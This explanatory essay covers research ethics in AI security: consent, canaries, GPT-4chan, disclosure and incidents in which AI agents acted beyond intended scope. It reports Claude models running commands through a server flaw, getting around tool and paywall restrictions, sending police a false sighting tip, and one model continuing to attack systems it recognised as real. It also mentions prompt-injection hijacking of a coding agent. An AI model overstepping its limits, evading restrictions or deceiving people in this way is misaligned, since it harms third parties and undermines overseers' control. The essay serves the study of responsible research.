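Experiments on live systems can affect people who never agreed to take part. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes researchers who sent deliberately flawed code to open-source projects to see whether the projects were vulnerable to such attacks. Neither the researchers nor their university's ethics board had recognised this as an experiment on people. Other programmers condemned the experiment, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Even a simple scan of the internet can crash a device or make a network's staff think the network is under attack.

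AI agents make such accidents more likely because they can take actions that the researcher never planned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
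- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. It left the tip form's name and contact fields empty.

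Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That is plausible for a single anonymous tip, but outsiders can't easily check the claim because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a simulated network, had already produced worse incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

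CyberScoop reports that three of the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation, citing the system's 2026 date as proof. An unreleased model stopped. Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

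Developers can also miss such incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked the fourth incident, which took place in January and came to light in August. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no other cases of similar severity.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing whether it could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

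The obvious safeguard is to test offline. Lent and colleagues praise a 2021 study of adversarial attacks that avoided real-world systems so that no users could be harmed. The network itself has to block the model's internet access, because telling a model that it has no access doesn't disconnect it. Someone should check that the block works before the test starts.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July. In October, it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

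Offline tests can't show how agents behave inside real companies. The llms.txt experiment did show this, but its packages ran on the machines of companies that had not agreed to take part.

### Real people's private data

Researchers who study leaks may expose the people they want to protect. If they extract a stranger's phone number from a model, they have to decide whether to keep it, publish it or tell the stranger. Some studies start with data that criminals have already stolen, such as the leaked passwords that Seputis and Langerak tried to rebuild from embeddings. Researchers have reason to prefer real passwords, since people may choose different ones when they know they are in a study, but the owners of the stolen passwords never agreed to take part.

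Researchers can study data leaks without putting real users' details at risk by using a synthetic canary, a piece of invented private data that they plant in a model's training text and later try to extract. Lent and colleagues give the example of Parikh and colleagues (2022), who used canaries in a data reconstruction attack for this reason.

Canaries can also make the evidence clearer, because lucky guesses are harder to rule out with real text. Suppose a researcher gives an invented patient a random nine-digit record number. If the trained model produces the whole number at the first attempt, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a blind guess has a one in a billion chance of being right.

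Only someone who controls the training data can plant a canary, so the method can't be used to test a finished commercial model. A random number may be easier or harder for a model to memorise than a diagnosis in an ordinary sentence. If researchers insert the number hundreds of times, they will probably overestimate the risk that the model leaks a detail that appears once.

### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had further trained GPT-J, a public language model, on posts from a section of the message board 4chan where users often express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reports that his bots then wrote more than 30,000 posts there over a few days. Many users were confused at first, but the bots posted so often that people worked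 out what they were.

Kilcher also released the trained model, a website where anyone could try it and code for running it on a server, but not the code for the bots. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, before the site disabled access. By then, others had posted copies elsewhere.

The deployment and the release raise separate problems. Deploying the bots made thousands of people part of an experiment without their knowledge. Fortune (2022) quotes the AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who pointed out that many of the forum's users were under age and that some belonged to the groups the bots insulted. Oakden-Rayner thought no ethics board for human research would have approved the experiment. Kilcher called the project a "prank" and replied that people on that forum expect bots and very bad language. Even if they do, they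 hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment.

The arguments for and against the release are more evenly balanced. Kilcher asked critics for a concrete case of harm, or a likely one that existing models could not have caused. The Gradient replies that the model saved people the work of building their own. That is right, though it may have been little work for anyone who already knew how to train a model. The article adds that the 1,400 downloads clearly weren't all by academics doing research. But nobody knows what the downloaders did with the model. The lack of a documented victim is weak evidence that the release was safe, because a target of anonymous abuse can rarely tell which model wrote it.

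According to Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, the company at first kept GPT-4chan online but required clear warnings and disabled the tool for running the model on its site. It thought the model would help researchers, partly because it did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that GPT-4chan and the models it beat all did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of this test, so a small lead there is very weak evidence of truthfulness.

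Kilcher could have kept most of the research benefit by giving the model only to researchers who asked for it, as he did with the logs of the bots' conversations. Hugging Face had no way to restrict downloads at the time, but he could have kept the file himself and answered requests by email.

### Using a community's language

Research on a less common language can harm its speakers even if it exposes nobody's data. Lent and colleagues found only one paper in their sample on a truly low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text. The paper presented an attack on a model that handles Tibetan, to draw attention to weak security for minority languages.

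Security researchers generally don't ask permission to attack software on their own computers, because this puts nobody else's system at risk. Researchers who work with minority languages increasingly ask the community first, because outsiders have often treated such languages as raw material. An experiment that uses a language only to break a model can look like another example of this. It can also show criminals where the model is weak without giving the language's speakers any better protection.

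Waiting for consent also has a downside, because it delays research while attackers already use less common languages to get around models' refusals. It is also often unclear who could consent for millions of speakers. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to work with some speakers from the start, ask them what could put their community at risk and test a defence along with the attack. This gives some of the people affected a chance to object, though it falls short of full community consent.

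### Publish or keep quiet?

Publishing an attack lets defenders prepare for it, but attackers can read the paper too. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which the security company Rapid7 found that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. The figure suggests that defenders often have very little time to react, though it doesn't show that publication caused the attacks, since some attackers may have known about the flaws already.

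Most of the cybersecurity field rejects secrecy as a long-term defence. Secrets are hard to keep, and a company that relies on one may wrongly believe it is safe. Defenders also have less time than attackers, because they have to keep systems running and deal with alerts. Leaving the code out of a paper that describes an attack may therefore hinder busy engineers more than determined criminals, who will rebuild the code themselves.

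Kohno and colleagues describe a case where publishing looks much less attractive. Researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody can update the device, and doctors are still giving it to new patients. Nobody will exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and publication would teach other researchers nothing new. The device adds ten years to a patient's life. The researchers must choose between disclosing the flaw to everyone and keeping it secret.

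Suppose researchers find a security flaw in a medical implant, and publishing it would prevent no attacks. Someone who judges actions by their consequences would not publish, because frightened patients might refuse the implant or have it removed. A person who starts from people's rights would publish anyway, on the grounds that patients are entitled to know about a flaw in a device inside their bodies.

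Real cases are usually less certain than this. Kohno and colleagues removed the uncertainty to make the moral disagreement visible. If there were even a small chance of a fatal attack, someone who cares only about consequences might reach the opposite conclusion. In a real case, researchers could also consult a regulator or a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which handles security problems and can warn the affected organisations privately.

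The dilemma is usually milder for language models, since most users can switch to another model more easily than a patient can replace an implant. A hospital that has built its records system around one abandoned model is in a position closer to the patient's.

### Why a dual-use checklist doesn't settle it

"Dual use" traditionally refers to technology with both civilian and military uses. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it for NLP as the malicious reuse of work created without harmful intent. This is very close to what other researchers call misuse. The 80-paper survey counted the two separately, which is why its figures are zero for one and 37% for the other.

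Kaffee and colleagues also surveyed NLP professionals in 2022. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse.

Only 48 people completed the questionnaire, and another 208 started it without finishing. Three of the 48 worked in Asia, where most of the research in Lent and colleagues' survey comes from, so these answers may not represent the researchers who publish most of the attacks.

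Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist to help researchers think about dual use. According to Lent and colleagues, it includes questions about whether others could use the work for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them, for example with disinformation. These questions can work well for a translation tool or a news summariser, because they may reveal a use that its makers never considered. For security research, however, the answer to all three will typically be "yes". A new jailbreak and a slightly better version of an old one can both help someone write propaganda, so the checklist can't help a researcher decide which of them to publish.

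More useful questions are how much the work adds to what attackers can already do, whether anyone can fix the flaw, and who would be harmed before it was fixed. By these criteria, a jailbreak that works on every major chatbot and has no known defence would be much riskier to publish than one that works only on a model nobody uses.

### How disclosure works

Security researchers usually deal with the publication dilemma by delaying publication. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it. The two sides often agree on a publication date, the developer prepares a fix, and they then publish the flaw with instructions for users. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, a public identifier for referring to it. Many companies pay for reports, and finding a serious flaw can establish a researcher's reputation.

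Security research can do a lot of good. rootxharsh and iamnoooob (2026, *Securing Internet-Critical Software*) found that an email address could carry a hidden command into GNU Savannah, the service that hosts the source code of Bash and hundreds of other widely used programs. They gained full control of the server and could have added a backdoor to Bash. Instead, they reported the flaw to the Free Software Foundation, kept looking for others and helped fix 26 vulnerabilities.

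Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and describing the contact in the paper. They cite a 2024 study, *Stealing part of a production language model*, whose team reported the attack to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

Language models make disclosure harder. A developer can't stop a model from producing hate speech by correcting a line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights. The developer may have to retrain the model, which can take months and cost a great deal, or add a filter that catches only some cases. The problem can also lie in the training data. When researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images, its creators took it offline, but the developers of models already trained on it still had to choose between retraining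 and accepting the risk.

Flaws in open-weight models can be hard to fix, because the maker may have stopped maintaining the model and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Lent and colleagues suggest contacting the maker anyway, or opening a public issue on the site that hosts the model. But a public issue also alerts attackers, so it suits minor flaws better than dangerous ones.

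Disclosure also takes more work as studies cover more models. A researcher can run the same attack on 30 models overnight, but writing to 30 developers, answering their questions and checking their fixes could take months.

### From report to fix

The differences are clearest when a code-execution flaw, such as the ones in Flowise, is set beside a chatbot that writes abuse about an ethnic group:

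| Stage | Code execution in Flowise | Hate speech from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the flaw | A harmless test command runs on the server | Testers collect many answers and agree on which are hateful |
| Finding someone to tell | Flowise's developers | The model's developer or the company that runs the chatbot |
| Getting an identifier | A CVE number | Usually none |
| Fixing it | New code | New instructions, a filter or more training |
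| Checking the fix | Repeat the attack and close variations | Test many wordings, groups and languages |
| What remains | Servers that nobody has updated | Downloaded copies of the old model, and wordings nobody tested |

With a CVE number, a company can search its systems for a known flaw and check whether it has installed the fix. Hateful model behaviour has no such identifier, so two teams may report the same behaviour in different words, and a business that uses the model may never hear about either report.

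The contrast has exceptions. New code doesn't always solve the problem. Flowise's list of forbidden patterns failed twice. xAI could remove the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts within a day, though this didn't change what the model had learned. HateBench's jailbreaks later stopped working on GPT-4, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, but still worked on Vicuna, whose weights anyone can download.

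Developers also sometimes deny that there is anything to fix. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got the coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic answered that the agent was working as designed. If a company responds like this, waiting another 90 days gives users no extra protection, and the case for publishing becomes much stronger.

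### Protecting people who report flaws

Researchers who report flaws can face legal threats. Kohno and colleagues mention a lawsuit that kept a paper out of a major security conference in 2013 and delayed its publication until 2015. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This is a policy, not a law, so a later government could change it, and it doesn't stop companies from suing.

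Another problem is that a company's terms of service may forbid the requests that testers of language models need to make. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will write racist abuse has to ask for some, and could lose their account as a result.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, with rules of conduct for testers. It also calls for developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected. This would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, and would save researchers from contacting each company separately. Researchers could also use it to report hate speech, though developers would still have to decide which reports to act on.

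In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to sue over it. This is useful, but a company can give up only its own right to sue. If a test reaches another organisation's systems, as in Anthropic's evaluations, the agreement does not bind that organisation.

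### Planning before the study

Researchers can prevent more harm before a study than after it. Once a model is public or an agent has entered a hospital's network, an ethics statement at the end of the paper comes too late to protect anyone. Lent and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider possible harms while they design and seek funding for a study, and to describe their decisions in the main text. Researchers should also weigh the harm of not doing the study, since an unstudied flaw may remain unfixed for years.

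A 2023 study of Ukraine's critical infrastructure has been cited as a good example of how to limit harm from research. The researchers wanted to scan internet-connected systems to see how the war had affected them, but a careless scan could have knocked out a service that civilians needed. They designed their scans to avoid interrupting traffic, let people opt out and protected the sensitive data they found. They also worked with a non-governmental organisation to tell the Ukrainian authorities about the weaknesses before publishing.
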